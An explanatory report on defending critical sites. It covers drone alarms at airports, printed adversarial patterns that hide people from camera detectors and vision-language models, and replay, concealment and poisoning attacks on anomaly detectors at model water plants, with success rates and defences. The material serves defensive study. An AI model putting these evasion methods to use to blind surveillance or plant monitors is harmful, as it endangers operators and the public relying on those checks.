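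Accounts conflict on why no alarm sounded. Fakti.bg says a detection system was apparently in place but missed the drone, and that the interior minister thought the attackers had probably modified the drone to get past the defences. Großwald's *Germany's Federal Prosecutor General Takes the Leipzig Drone Case* reports that Leipzig was still waiting for its system. Deutschlandfunk's *Neues System zur Drohnenerkennung an Flughäfen in Hamburg und Stuttgart eingerichtet* (2026) supports this, saying two months later that Leipzig's system would start operating that week. The drone therefore more likely went undetected because the system was not yet running, although the airport may have had some older equipment. If the minister is also right, the new system might still miss a similarly modified drone.

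The cameras did record the drone, so detecting it required a person or software to look for drones in the images, not just better sensors.

### When to close the airport

An airport that closes on every weak alarm will close for birds and stars mistaken for drones, but waiting for strong evidence may let a drone through. A rough calculation shows why managers tend to close. Suppose a closure costs €500,000, about DLR's minimum average per incident, and a collision or bombing would cost €500 million, an invented figure. If closing were certain to prevent the harm, it would save money on average whenever the chance of harm was above 500,000 / 500,000,000, or 0.1%. Even a report that is 99% likely to be wrong could therefore justify stopping flights.

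The calculation generously assumes that every real drone would cause harm and that closing the runway would prevent it. Most real drones near airports are not about to hit anything, so the chance of harm is much smaller than the chance of a drone. Closing a runway also does not protect parked aircraft, which were the apparent target at Leipzig, and it can add danger. A cargo jet broke off its landing at Leipzig because of the security alert and hit an object that prosecutors suspect was a second drone. DLR warns that diversions can leave individual flights short of fuel.

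Airports rely on closures partly because they have few other options. Danish officials decided against shooting down drones at Copenhagen's airport because it was full of people and planes. Jamming a drone's radio link could disturb an airport's own radio and navigation systems. Eric Schouten, who runs a Dutch security firm, said civilian airports in Europe might track drones but could not yet bring them down (Associated Press' *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone at a key* (2026)).

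A power station or gas terminal has no landing aircraft to protect, so its operator can respond to a first alarm by just sending a guard outside or turning a camera. This lets the operator set a lower alarm threshold than an airport can. Shutting down the plant would require much stronger evidence. German law largely leaves these choices to the operators of critical facilities, who must analyse their own risks and take suitable measures, which may include drone detection. In its April answer, the government named no minimum technical standard.

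### Disruption without an attack

An adversary can benefit from false alarms without endangering anyone. The Copenhagen closure would have cost the same if the objects had been stars. The adversary also benefits when defenders move their equipment. Denmark's forces sent much of their counter-drone equipment to help the police, which made it harder to react quickly at their own bases. They also deployed frigates, fighter jets and infantry vehicles against objects, many of which nobody ever identified.

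Nervous defenders can add to the danger by firing before they check whether an object is a crewed aircraft. On 28 September soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 shots at a suspected drone. About 15 minutes earlier, someone there had checked another light against a flight-tracking site, which indicated an airliner at 2,800 metres. The Defence Command checked the air traffic for the object the soldiers shot at only after the shooting, and judged it unlikely that they had fired at a crewed aircraft.

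People can also credit an adversary with closures it did not cause. Denmark's justice minister said that in hybrid warfare the adversary does not reveal itself, so the authorities may never explain some cases. That is probably true, but it also means a state can look more capable than it is because people expect it to be behind every sighting.

### Asking for a second sensor

Within days, the Danish forces changed how they reported sightings. At first every report carried the heading "drone incident", even if nobody had confirmed a drone. On 29 September they switched to "report of air observation", and from the next day staff could record how likely it was that the object was a drone. Some of their stronger cases already had a second source, such as a thermal camera that confirmed what soldiers saw over an air base. The command now wants equipment that measures distance, records radar tracks,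 pictures and sound by day and night, and feeds everything into one system.

A site that acts only when two kinds of sensor detect a drone will miss some drones, and it would never act if only one sensor were working. A graded response avoids some of these failures. One alarm starts a search, and a second from a different kind of sensor justifies a closure. Dutch controllers already respond in steps when a pilot reports a drone. They warn nearby pilots, change runway use if the information supports it, and call the aviation police. Large airports often close a single runway, but most regional airports have only one and must stop all flights.

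The second check has to be quick. An airport can hold its flights for ten minutes with little disruption, but a four-hour wait causes most of the damage that the check was supposed to prevent.

Agreement between sensors shows only that a drone is there, not whether it is dangerous. *UAS detection and countermeasures*, from the trade magazine Drones, notes that detection alone doesn't distinguish permitted drones from others. The European Commission's plan, as summarised by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), therefore aims to use several kinds of sensor to separate legal from unauthorised flights, and to share one picture of the air among civilian, police and military authorities. If an adversary flew a cheap, harmless drone past the fence, every sensor would correctly detect it, and the airport would still have to decide whether to close.

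By October 2026 all eight of Germany's large airports had detection systems or were about to switch them on. The relevant incidents DLR counted in 2025 were spread over 25 airports, at least 17 of which are not among those eight. Some of these, such as Nuremberg and Memmingen, have their own detection equipment, but at smaller airports a single false alarm is more likely to stop all traffic.

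## Security cameras that recognise people and vehicles

At Leipzig, a camera recorded the drone more than four hours before anyone noticed it. Few sites have enough guards to watch every camera, so many use software that alerts a guard when it detects a person or vehicle. Since 2019 researchers have shown that a person can sometimes hide from this software by holding or wearing a printed pattern, though this works much less well in front of a real camera than in computer tests.

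### From picture to alarm

A *vision detector* is a model trained on pictures in which people drew boxes around the objects. Given a new picture, it draws its own boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) explains how YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, does this. YOLOv2 divides the picture into cells 32 pixels square and makes five guesses per cell. Each guess consists of a box, a score for whether the box contains any object, and a score for each kind of object. A picture 416 pixels square has 13 × 13 = 169 cells and therefore 845 guesses, nearly all of them about background.

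The software then discards every box that scores below the threshold. If someone in a dark coat at the edge of a lit area scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.4 shows the guard a box. At 0.5 the guard sees no box and can't know that the model nearly raised an alarm. Many systems add a rule, such as alerting the guard only when a "person" box appears in a *sterile zone*, an area where nobody should be.

Some newer systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes a picture and a written request, such as "locate the person", and returns the coordinates of a box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the model gives no confidence score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Some of these models also return coordinates whether or not the person is visible. This could cause constant false alarms at an empty fence, but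 Liang and colleagues tested only pictures containing exactly one person, so their results cannot show how often it happens.

### Printed patterns, 2019 to 2026

Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, made a pattern about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. When they pasted it onto digital pictures of pedestrians, the detection rate of the YOLOv2 detector fell from 100% to 26%. The starting rate was 100% because they counted only people YOLOv2 had already found. A square of random noise reduced the rate to 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost. They also filmed people holding a printed version, which they thought worked quite well when held in the right place, but they gave no detection rate. The pattern worked poorly against a detector with a different design.

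According to the 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, researchers have tried to evade surveillance cameras with patterns on T-shirts and on the face, arms and legs. Few of the early tests measured how the effect changed with distance or light, but several later ones did.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patterns with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles. Average precision, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of detections that are correct, rose from about 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres, so the patterns lost much of their effect as the distance grew. They also worked less well in brighter light. The test had only 540 frames, or 18 per pattern, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle, so the trends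 are more reliable than any single figure.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a more controlled test. The researchers stood life-size cardboard figures of celebrities in a laboratory with fixed lighting and showed the patterns on a screen, so that only the pattern changed between trials. The effect generally weakened as the distance increased from 2 to 9 metres, but with large, unexplained spikes. In trials with real people, the patterns failed in most cases when the person moved or turned.

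Moving cameras gave a similar result. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove towards a person from 20 metres away. The detector's confidence was above 90% when the person held blank paper. The printed pattern hid the person without interruption only over the last 4 metres, which took just over two seconds, so the car averaged at most about 7 kilometres an hour over that stretch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found its printed pattern most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres.

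In October 2026, Liang and colleagues compared six current detectors and five current vision-language models small enough to run on a device near the camera. They first covered part of each person with a plain grey square and kept only the pictures in which the model still found the person. They then replaced the square with a pattern made for that model. The patterns defeated the detectors in 18% to 78% of those pictures and the vision-language models in 9% to 58%. Results varied much more between individual models than between the two types, so buying a vision-language model is not in itself a defence.

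Rephrasing the request to one vision-language model, without changing the pattern, raised its failure rate from 9% to as much as 43%. Rewording lowered another model's failure rate from 14% to 2%. A buyer should therefore test a model with the exact request the site will use.

Some models failed by drawing no box, while others drew a box in the wrong place. For perimeter cameras, a missing box is probably the worse failure. Cameras at a fence normally detect nobody, so no one investigates when there is no box, whereas a misplaced box might still bring the picture to a guard, who would see the intruder. Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box more dangerous, because a system can detect a missing answer as a failure. This is true of a robot looking for an object that is known to be there.

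### Why the effect shrinks in front of a real camera

Digital tests usually favour the attacker, because software pastes the pattern flat onto the image of the person, in perfect colour, and the researchers know every detail of the model they want to fool.

Distance removes most of the detail from a pattern meant to fool the software. A camera with a 90-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers a width of 6 metres at a distance of 3 metres, so a 40-centimetre pattern is 128 pixels across. At 30 metres the view is 60 metres wide and the pattern is about 13 pixels across. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide before analysing it, only about four of those pixels remain, and hardly any pattern can survive that. The shrinking also makes people at that distance hard to detect, because a person 1.7 metres tall is then only about 18 pixels high.

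Angle matters as well. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patterns to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. They wanted an image classifier, a model that names the object in a picture, to give a particular wrong answer. These were the success rates:

| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
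|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | not given |

The 67% is an outlier, which suggests that good results at a few angles can't prove a camera safe. Yuan and Zhang also simulated the same views by pasting the pattern onto digital pictures. For close views at more than 45 degrees, the simulation predicted a 60% success rate, but the printed pattern almost never worked.

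The attacker's knowledge of the detection model may matter most. The researchers who used cardboard figures also tested their patterns on detectors they had not designed them for. Some worked fairly well on digital pictures, but the results in front of a camera were too poor to report. An attacker who does not know which model a site uses is in a similar position. A supplier that builds its product on a free public model makes the attacker's job easier, because anyone can download the model and practise on it.

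Evasion works mostly at short range, from the front, and against a detection model the attacker knows. A camera at a door or turnstile sees people from 2 metres away, but a mast camera watching a long fence seldom does.

### Darkness, weather and blocked views

Ordinary conditions can cause losses of similar size without any help from an attacker. Liang and colleagues also ran their eleven models on 999 street pictures taken from a moving vehicle, with no pattern in them. On ordinary photographs the models had found 83% to 100% of people. In the street they found 28% to 91%, and on average they failed on about a quarter of people who were not trying to hide. (Some of those failures were boxes that overlapped the person too little to count.)

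SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), which covers AI at ports and airports, lists snow, rain, fog, darkness, reflections, vehicles that block the view and liquid sprayed on the lens as conditions that reduce detection. It gives no figures for their effects, and none of the tests of printed patterns described above included rain, fog or glare. The random-noise square from 2019 lowered detection by 13 points while covering only part of the body, which gives a rough figure for the effect of a blocked view.

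A site comparing the two kinds of weakness should consider how often each occurs. If, to use invented numbers, a camera misses 20% of ordinary intruders and 50% of those who carry a pattern, and one intruder in a hundred carries one, the patterns add only 0.3 percentage points to the share of intruders missed. Operators of critical sites can't rely on that average, because the rare intruder who prepares carefully is the one they fear most. But such an intruder could also wait for fog or disable the camera. The drone at Leipzig did not need to fool anything, and Hamas's fighters shot at the cameras on the Gaza barrier.

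Unlike a bullet or a spray can, a pattern leaves the camera working, so nothing looks broken. But it usually fools only the software, and a guard who looks at the picture will see a person carrying a strange square. Patterns are therefore most dangerous where guards see only the pictures that the software selects.

### Defences and their costs

The cheapest defence is to judge several frames together. SINTRA's software follows each object from frame to frame and raises an alarm only if the event persists, which removes brief glitches and single altered frames. Whether this also helps against a printed pattern depends on the rule. The table assumes five frames with independent errors and uses the 26% from 2019 for a person with a pattern:

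| Rule | Ordinary person, 90% per frame | Person with a pattern, 26% per frame | Harmless scene, 1% per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any frame has a box | Over 99.9% | 78% | 4.9% |
| Alarm if at least three do | 99% | 11% | 0.001% |

Requiring a detection in three frames before raising an alarm almost eliminates false alarms and barely reduces detection of ordinary intruders, but it makes a pattern designed to fool the detector far more effective. A site could use this stricter rule for alarms and have a guard review the weaker detections, though that takes staff time. The frames are not really independent, because a pattern on a jacket appears in all of them. In the car test, the detector lost the person for more than two continuous seconds.

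A second sensor gives stronger protection if it does not rely on the same image as the first. The SINTRA project's system at the Finnish port of Kemi points two cameras at the same fence from different sides and adds microphones and sensors that detect vibration or somebody approaching. Clothing does not affect a vibration sensor. The combination needs more equipment and careful alignment of the cameras, and it produces more nuisance alarms because wind shakes fences. SINTRA gives no detection rates for the combined system.

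Thermal cameras work in the dark, but crafted patterns can cause errors in the software that interprets their images. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives examples of models that match infrared images to words labelling people as zebras, giraffes and elephants. Before the researchers added the pattern, the models had labelled the same people correctly with at least 88% confidence.

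Developers can also train models on altered images. Adding darkness, snow, blur and partly hidden people to the training pictures is worthwhile even if nobody ever attacks, because it addresses the models' ordinary weaknesses. Training against patterns meant to fool the detector has less predictable results. Zheng and colleagues used a much wider variety of examples to retrain three programs that find and erase such patterns before the detector analyses the picture. Against one pattern not in the training set, the detector's average precision rose from 4% to 71% with one program, but only from 18% to 22% with another.

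Such defensive programs also take time to run. Of the nine that Zheng and colleagues timed, the fastest needed 44 thousandths of a second per picture and the slowest about 30 seconds, long enough for an intruder to run 150 metres. In tests with printed patterns, the slowest program sometimes mistook people for patterns and removed them, which would help an intruder. When the attacker could adapt to the defences, several lost much of their benefit. The slowest program held up relatively well, so a site may have to choose between speed and resistance to a well-informed attacker.

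Tamper alarms are simple and deal with the most likely attacks. They detect when a picture goes dark, blurs or freezes, or when the camera has been moved. Dirt, low sun and spiders also set them off, and someone has to check each time. SINTRA's design gives each sensor a trust score, and if a camera freezes, the system isolates or ignores its data. That keeps bad data out of the analysis, but it also stops the system from using the camera, which is what an intruder who froze it wanted. The system should therefore also send a guard when the trust score falls.

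SINTRA recommends that a system automatically raise its confidence threshold for alerts when it detects possible manipulation. This would limit a flood of forged alarms, but it would also make it easier for an intruder to pass unnoticed. At a fence, it is usually safer to keep the threshold unchanged and ask a person to look.

### What certification covers

Britain has tested surveillance software against recorded film for years. CAST's *Imagery library for intelligent detection systems* describes a government benchmark called i-LIDS, with scenarios such as a sterile zone, a parked vehicle and abandoned baggage. Testers use private recordings, so suppliers cannot tune their products to the test, and the government lists successful products in a catalogue for security managers at critical sites. But the people in a recording can't adapt to the software, so passing shows only that a system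 detects the intruders in the film.

An international standard for testing this kind of software came out in February 2026. *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (SIST, 2026), the Slovenian edition, includes tests for sterile zones, people crossing a line or loitering, bad weather and several degrees of difficulty, as well as a check that the system detects abnormal video. None of the headings in its first thirteen clauses mentions an adversary who adapts. European countries must adopt the standard by April 2027 and withdraw conflicting ones by April 2029, so it will probably shape what many buyers ask for.

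ITEA reports that the usual benchmark scores for surveillance video do not reward a model for raising the alarm early and can hide overfitting to one scene.

Tests with live intruders come closer to what an operator needs. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes* describes how Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) tests perimeter sensors. Its laboratories stage attacks to measure the detection rate and run the sensor for months to measure false alarms. The full evaluation takes about 250 days. Products that pass receive one of three classes, based on how capable an attacker they can resist. NPSA shares the classes only with government and critical sites, which keeps them from intruders. Every test uses the same method, so buyers can compare products, but this limits testers' freedom to devise attacks on a particular product.

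The trials leave out attacks on control panels and power supplies. The authority has a separate assurance scheme, CAPSS, for cameras and other security devices connected to a network, which takes 6 to 12 months on average, according to NPSA's *CAPSS CSE Buyers Guide*. A site would want both kinds of assurance, since attackers on 7 October also broke into the cameras of Israeli towns. In December 2023 only the scheme for sensors mounted on fences and other barriers was open to new products, while the authority reviewed the other four.

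A pass lasts two years. To renew it, the manufacturer lists what has changed, and a laboratory spends about two days comparing the changes with the current standard. Unless the laboratory recommends a new evaluation, nobody has to repeat the staged attacks until the twelfth year. This is reasonable for a buried cable, but a learned model can behave differently after a single software update, and a list of changes may not show which intruders it has started to miss.

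## Anomaly detectors tested on model water plants

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran by changing how fast they spun. Meanwhile, it showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings, so their screens showed nothing wrong.

The case involved no AI, but software that checked the same readings one at a time would have done no better. An anomaly detector has a better chance because a plant's readings depend on one another, which makes them hard to fake consistently. Researchers have tested such detectors on model water plants, first with ordinary attacks and then with attacks also designed to fool the detector.

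### How a detector learns what is normal

Many of these detectors learn only from records of normal operation, because few plants have records of attacks. Some predict the next reading from the last few. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) used one that takes 12 seconds of readings from a plant's sensors, pumps and valves to predict the next ones.

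Other detectors try to reconstruct the readings they receive. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the original from the compressed version. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* (Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, 2024) describes one that compresses a water network's readings into 18 numbers. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings closely and unfamiliar ones badly. Both kinds of detector raise an alarm when the error, which is the gap between the model's output and the reported reading, passes a threshold.

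In an invented example, 1,000 litres of water change a tank's level by 10 centimetres. A pump adds 600 litres a minute and the town draws 400, so the level should rise by 2 centimetres a minute. A prediction detector with a threshold of 1 centimetre can learn this from the records without being given the rule. Just before the third minute, an intruder opens an unmetered drain that releases 500 litres a minute.

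| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Predicted level (cm) | Reported level (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 302.0 | 302.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 304.1 | 304.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 306.0 | 301.0 | 5.0 |

The detector raises an alarm within a minute. A plain low-level alarm set at 100 centimetres would take more than an hour to sound.

If the drain lets out only 30 litres a minute, the error is 0.3 centimetres each minute and never passes the threshold. Jia and colleagues' detector therefore also adds up the errors over time, after subtracting a small allowance for noise. Ordinary errors go up and down, so they mostly cancel out in the total. With an allowance of 0.1 centimetres, the total in this example grows by 0.2 centimetres a minute and passes a limit of 2 centimetres after 11 minutes.

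Now suppose the intruder copies Stuxnet and replaces the level readings with a recording from a night when the pump was off and the level was falling by 4 centimetres a minute. The flow meters still show the pump running, so the detector predicts a rise of 2 centimetres, and the error is 6 centimetres, larger than before. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, found that replaying old readings in data from water networks also increased the number of alarms if the intruder controlled less than 95% of the readings.

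### The model plants

SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It can make about 19 litres of drinking water a minute, in six stages, and engineers from Singapore's water agency helped design it. The published data record 51 sensors, pumps and valves every second for 11 days, first during normal operation and then during a period with 36 staged attacks, such as forging a tank's level reading so that pumps respond wrongly. According to *SRLR* (2025), about 12% of the readings in the second period come from attacks. A sister testbed, WADI, distributes water to model consumers.

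The BATADAL competition (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) used data from a computer simulation of a town's water network. The data cover a year without attacks, six months with seven attacks, and a three-month test period with seven more, with roughly one set of readings an hour.

These data sets let researchers compare detectors on identical attacks without endangering anyone's water, but the scores need careful interpretation. Researchers usually score each second separately. An average SWaT attack lasted about 25 minutes, so a detector that missed the first ten minutes of every attack would score 60%. So would one that caught three attacks in five from start to finish and missed the rest, though an operator would much prefer the one that detected every attack late. Researchers also tend to choose the threshold using labelled attacks, as Jia and colleagues did, but a real plant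 would have few or none.

### Fourteen detectors under attack

In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors, ten on SWaT data and four on BATADAL data. The detectors ranged from simple decision trees to neural networks, and on ordinary data they caught between 51% and 99% of the attack readings.

In the strongest test, a program could submit altered readings to the detector, observe whether it raised an alarm and try again. The program could change sensor readings within their normal range, but not the recorded state of pumps and valves, and it had no information about how the detector worked. Six of the results were:

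| Detector | Detection rate, ordinary data | Detection rate, under attack | Share of alarms that were real, ordinary data | Share of alarms that were real, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 98% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 85% | 100% | 82% | 12% |
| Neural network with a smoothing filter | 85% | 98% | 96% | 27% |
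| Nearest neighbour | 55% | 37% | 25% | 4% |
| Decision tree trained on altered data | 59% | 37% | 12% | 5% |

The detection rate fell to about zero for ten of the 14 detectors, including the two most accurate. The support vector machine, which draws a boundary between normal and hostile readings, caught every attack because it flagged every reading as hostile. Its accuracy was therefore 12%, the share of attack readings in the data. Ghosh and colleagues count it among the detectors that kept some robustness, but a detector that always raises an alarm is useless to an operator.

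Five of the ten detectors also scored 0% for accuracy, meaning they missed all the attacks and flagged all the harmless readings. This happened because the program was designed both to hide attacks and to provoke false alarms in ordinary data. An intruder who wants to stay hidden would leave the ordinary data alone, since constant false alarms would send staff looking for the cause. The detection rate is therefore the figure that matters for concealment. False alarms would help an intruder who wants staff to stop paying attention.

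The good scores on ordinary data also overstate how well the detectors would work in a real plant, because attacks make up 12% of the SWaT test data and are far rarer in practice. Even the best detector's false alarm rate of about 0.2% would mean nearly three minutes of false alarms a day at one reading a second.

### Could an intruder do this in a real plant?

The main objection to these tests is that they give the intruder more power than a real one would have. An intruder who tries out altered readings on a live detector risks setting off the alarm with each attempt, and few intruders could alter most of a plant's sensors at will. The program in *FEVA-ICS* also chose its alterations for about a minute of SWaT data at a time, with the whole minute's readings available. On a live feed, an intruder would have to alter the first reading before the later ones existed.

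An intruder might evade a plant's live detector by practising on a different one. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on four pairs of detectors, altering readings to fool one detector and then trying them on the other. In three pairs, between 74% and 96% of the altered readings also fooled the second detector. In the fourth pair only 12% did, and there one detector analysed short sequences while the other analysed single moments. Four pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a plant running two detectors should choose ones that treat time differently.

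Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, examined whether an intruder could carry out nine earlier evasion methods. They found serious obstacles to five. Some of these require the intruder to know readings that the plant has not produced yet, or to change ones that the control room has already stored. Others require recordings of an attack to practise on, and making those recordings would trigger the alarm. Three of the four methods they considered practical came from Erba's own earlier work, and the fourth was plain replay.

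They then tried to conceal attacks on a simulated town water network whose controllers exchanged genuine industrial network messages. They made 25 attempts, against one autoencoder. These are the results for six of the attacks:

| Attack | Detection rate without concealment | Detection rate with concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Drain a tank by forging its level | 100% | 80% to 85% |
| Drain the same tank by switching off pumps | 86% | 81% to 85% |
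| Overflow a second tank by forging its level | 100% | 91% to 92% |
| Overflow a third tank by forging its level | 35% | 26% to 47% |
| Overflow a fourth tank by opening a valve | 25% | 34% |
| Repeat the attack on the fourth tank | 25% | 5% to 32% |

In 15 of the 25 attempts at concealment, the detector still caught at least 80% of the attack readings. Seven attempts made detection more likely, three of them by only one percentage point. The clearest success cut the detection rate from 25% to 5%, against an attack that the detector mostly missed even without concealment.

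That success was partly an accident. When the researchers replayed recorded network messages for several readings at once, the network software produced errors and some readings froze at old values. The mixture of frozen and replayed readings disrupted the detector more than a clean replay did. In a real plant, the errors might have revealed the intruder to anyone monitoring the network itself.

Most evasion attempts in the experiment replayed only one to four of the 39 recorded values, which favoured the detector. A few gave the intruder an advantage by using a learned method that could alter everything the control room received, with the simulation paused while the method did its calculations. Even then, the learned method never lowered a detection rate by more than about 20 percentage points.

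In 2019, Erba and colleagues reduced a detector's detection rate on data from WADI from 68% to 12% by altering only four of 82 sensors, and they showed that their methods could run in real time on a physical testbed. According to the later paper, simple forged patterns prepared in advance, without reference to any particular detector, had also evaded a wide range of published detectors.

The two experiments used different plants, so their results don't contradict each other. The score of zero in *FEVA-ICS* is probably close to the worst case, and a typical intruder would probably do less well and less reliably. That unreliability gives a plant some protection, because an intruder who can't rehearse doesn't know whether a forged reading will hide the attack or expose it. But a plant can't count on intruders being unprepared. The intruder who attacked the smaller Polish heat plant had explored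 its network for a week, which would have been long enough to record plenty of normal readings.

### Training on altered readings, and smoothing

Training on altered readings, known as *adversarial training*, has given mixed results for water systems, as it did for cameras. In *FEVA-ICS*, it did not help a simple statistical model, whose detection rate fell to zero with or without it. It did help a decision tree, which kept a detection rate of 37% instead of zero. However, 88% of the tree's alarms were already false on ordinary data, so few operators would want to use that tree.

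Flatscher and colleagues tried adversarial training on an autoencoder with BATADAL data. They assumed an intruder who knew everything about the detector, and counted how much of the attack data the intruder failed to disguise:

| Readings the intruder could alter | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 18% |
| A quarter | 42% | 44% |
| One | 61% | 58% |

When the intruder could alter every reading, adversarial training nearly doubled the average size of the change needed to fool the detector, but more attempts succeeded. The detector's ordinary performance hardly changed. Adding random noise during training, which takes less computation, also gave no consistent improvement. Limiting the intruder's access helped far more than either training method.

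Jia and colleagues tested a separate program built only to recognise altered data. Half of their test data were altered, so guessing would score 50%. On SWaT, a program trained on sensor readings altered by 10% did no better than guessing when the alterations were 1%. A program trained on the 1% alterations did much better, and one version recognised about 99% of cases whatever the size of the change. An operator who tries this defence should train it on the smallest alterations that matter, but still has to guess what kind of alteration an intruder will use.

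One neural network in *FEVA-ICS* received its readings through a smoothing filter, which combines 101 successive values, or about 100 seconds of SWaT data, so that brief or small changes have less effect. The network kept a detection rate of 98% under the strongest test, but its false alarm rate rose from about 0.5% to 37%, so roughly three in four of its alarms were false. This is still better than missing the attacks. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the filter may explain the result, but they did not test the same network without it. Smoothing also tends to delay the alarm, which matters more for a burst pipe than for a slowly draining tank.

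### Checking readings against the rules of the plant

The change in a tank's water level must match what flows in and out. An operator can write such rules and check every set of readings against them, much as grid control rooms check measurements against the laws of electricity. Other rules come from the way engineers programmed the plant. On SWaT, for example, when a tank is low, its inlet valve should open within 12 seconds. SWaT's rule checker uses 23 rules of this sort and no machine learning.

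Jia and colleagues found that, without the rules, altering sensor, pump and valve readings reduced a learned detector's accuracy on SWaT from 89% to 29%. The rules caught 88% of these alterations, which brought the accuracy back to 86%. The researchers then changed the attack to search for combinations of pump and valve readings that satisfied the rules, and the accuracy fell to 40%. The attacker in this second test was an insider who knew every detail of the learned detector and could check whether a given set of readings passed the rules. Without being able to check this, an attacker would find it much harder to evade both the detector and the rules.

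One rule was broken in 71% of the alterations that the checker caught, and seven rules were never broken. A plant could use a test like this to find which parts of its process have no useful rule.

*Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on SWaT in which attacks on rules that a program had learned from data raised false alarms by up to 80%. Nine rules that the researchers derived from the plant's design produced no false alarms under the same attacks, but did not detect them either. Rules written by engineers are harder to disturb, but they cover only the failures that the engineers thought of.

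### A hidden test signal

Replayed readings can't reflect what is happening now, so operators can detect them by adding small random variations to the plant's control commands and checking that the readings respond. In the invented tank, a controller could delay each pump start by a random whole number of seconds from one to ten. The level reading should then begin to rise when the pump starts. An old recording would match one start by chance one time in ten, and five starts in a row one time in 100,000.

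Laboratory tests support the idea against simple replay attacks. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017), the detector missed a replay attack on a small control testbed when the signal was off and raised an alarm almost at once when it was on. An adversary who had learned how the system behaved stayed below the alarm threshold most of the time. Varying the signal over time helped the detector only slightly.

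Researchers have since applied the method to larger testbeds. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra tested it against replay attacks on WADI in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS* (2022). *Time Constant* (2024) describes a version for SWaT that, like the tank example, adds a random delay to a control action and looks for that delay in the sensor readings.

A related method checks the controllers instead of the water. *Scanning the Cycle* (2021) identifies a controller by the timing of its program, to detect a device impersonating it or a recording of its messages. The researchers tested the method on SWaT's six controllers and on eight devices from other equipment, and reported high accuracy with few enough false alarms for one operator to handle.

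A hidden signal makes the plant run slightly worse than it could. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) treats the choice of signal as a balance between how often it exposes a replay and how much it disturbs the process. Starting a pump ten seconds late does not harm a water tank, but a process that needs quick and precise control may not tolerate such a delay. The signal also has to stay secret, because an intruder who can read the commands and calculate the right response can forge it.

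### Readings that take another route

Flatscher and colleagues' figures show the benefit of keeping some readings out of an intruder's reach. An intruder who could alter every reading failed to disguise 23% of the attack data. An intruder who could alter only one failed to disguise 61%, even though the researchers let the intruder pick the most useful reading. The 95% figure for replay also supports protecting some readings.

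Judging by the four sensors at WADI, the choice of protected readings may matter more than the number. A protected reading is most useful if it depends physically on the ones an intruder would want to forge. For the invented tank, a second level gauge with its own transmitter would be more useful than ten protected temperature sensors elsewhere in the plant.

A pump's electricity use could also serve as a check, since a pump that moves water draws power whatever its controller reports. Moradpoor and colleagues built a simulated water treatment system that records the voltage and current of its pumps along with flow, temperature and tank level. Their study tested ways to fool detectors but no defences, so how much power readings would help remains unmeasured. The readings would also have to come from a meter that doesn't report through the pump's own controller, and they would miss an intruder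 who opened a drain, since draining needs no pump.

Erba and colleagues wrote in 2019 that authenticating every sensor signal, so that the control room can verify its source, would eventually prevent this kind of forgery at the plant but would hinder normal operation. Many older devices can't support authentication. The researchers also point out that an intruder could instead break into the computer that runs the detector or the one that stores the readings, and a separate sensor route would not prevent that.

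### When the training data contain attacks

All of these defences assume that the detector was trained on clean data. Records of an attack or fault that nobody noticed or labelled could enter the training data as normal operation. An intruder could also add such records on purpose. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used SWaT data to test how such records affect 11 detectors.

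They mixed attack readings into the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10%. Most of the detectors learned from about 77 hours of normal readings, so 1% is equivalent to leaving in about 46 minutes of attack data by mistake. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Clean training data | Worst result with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that analyses sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
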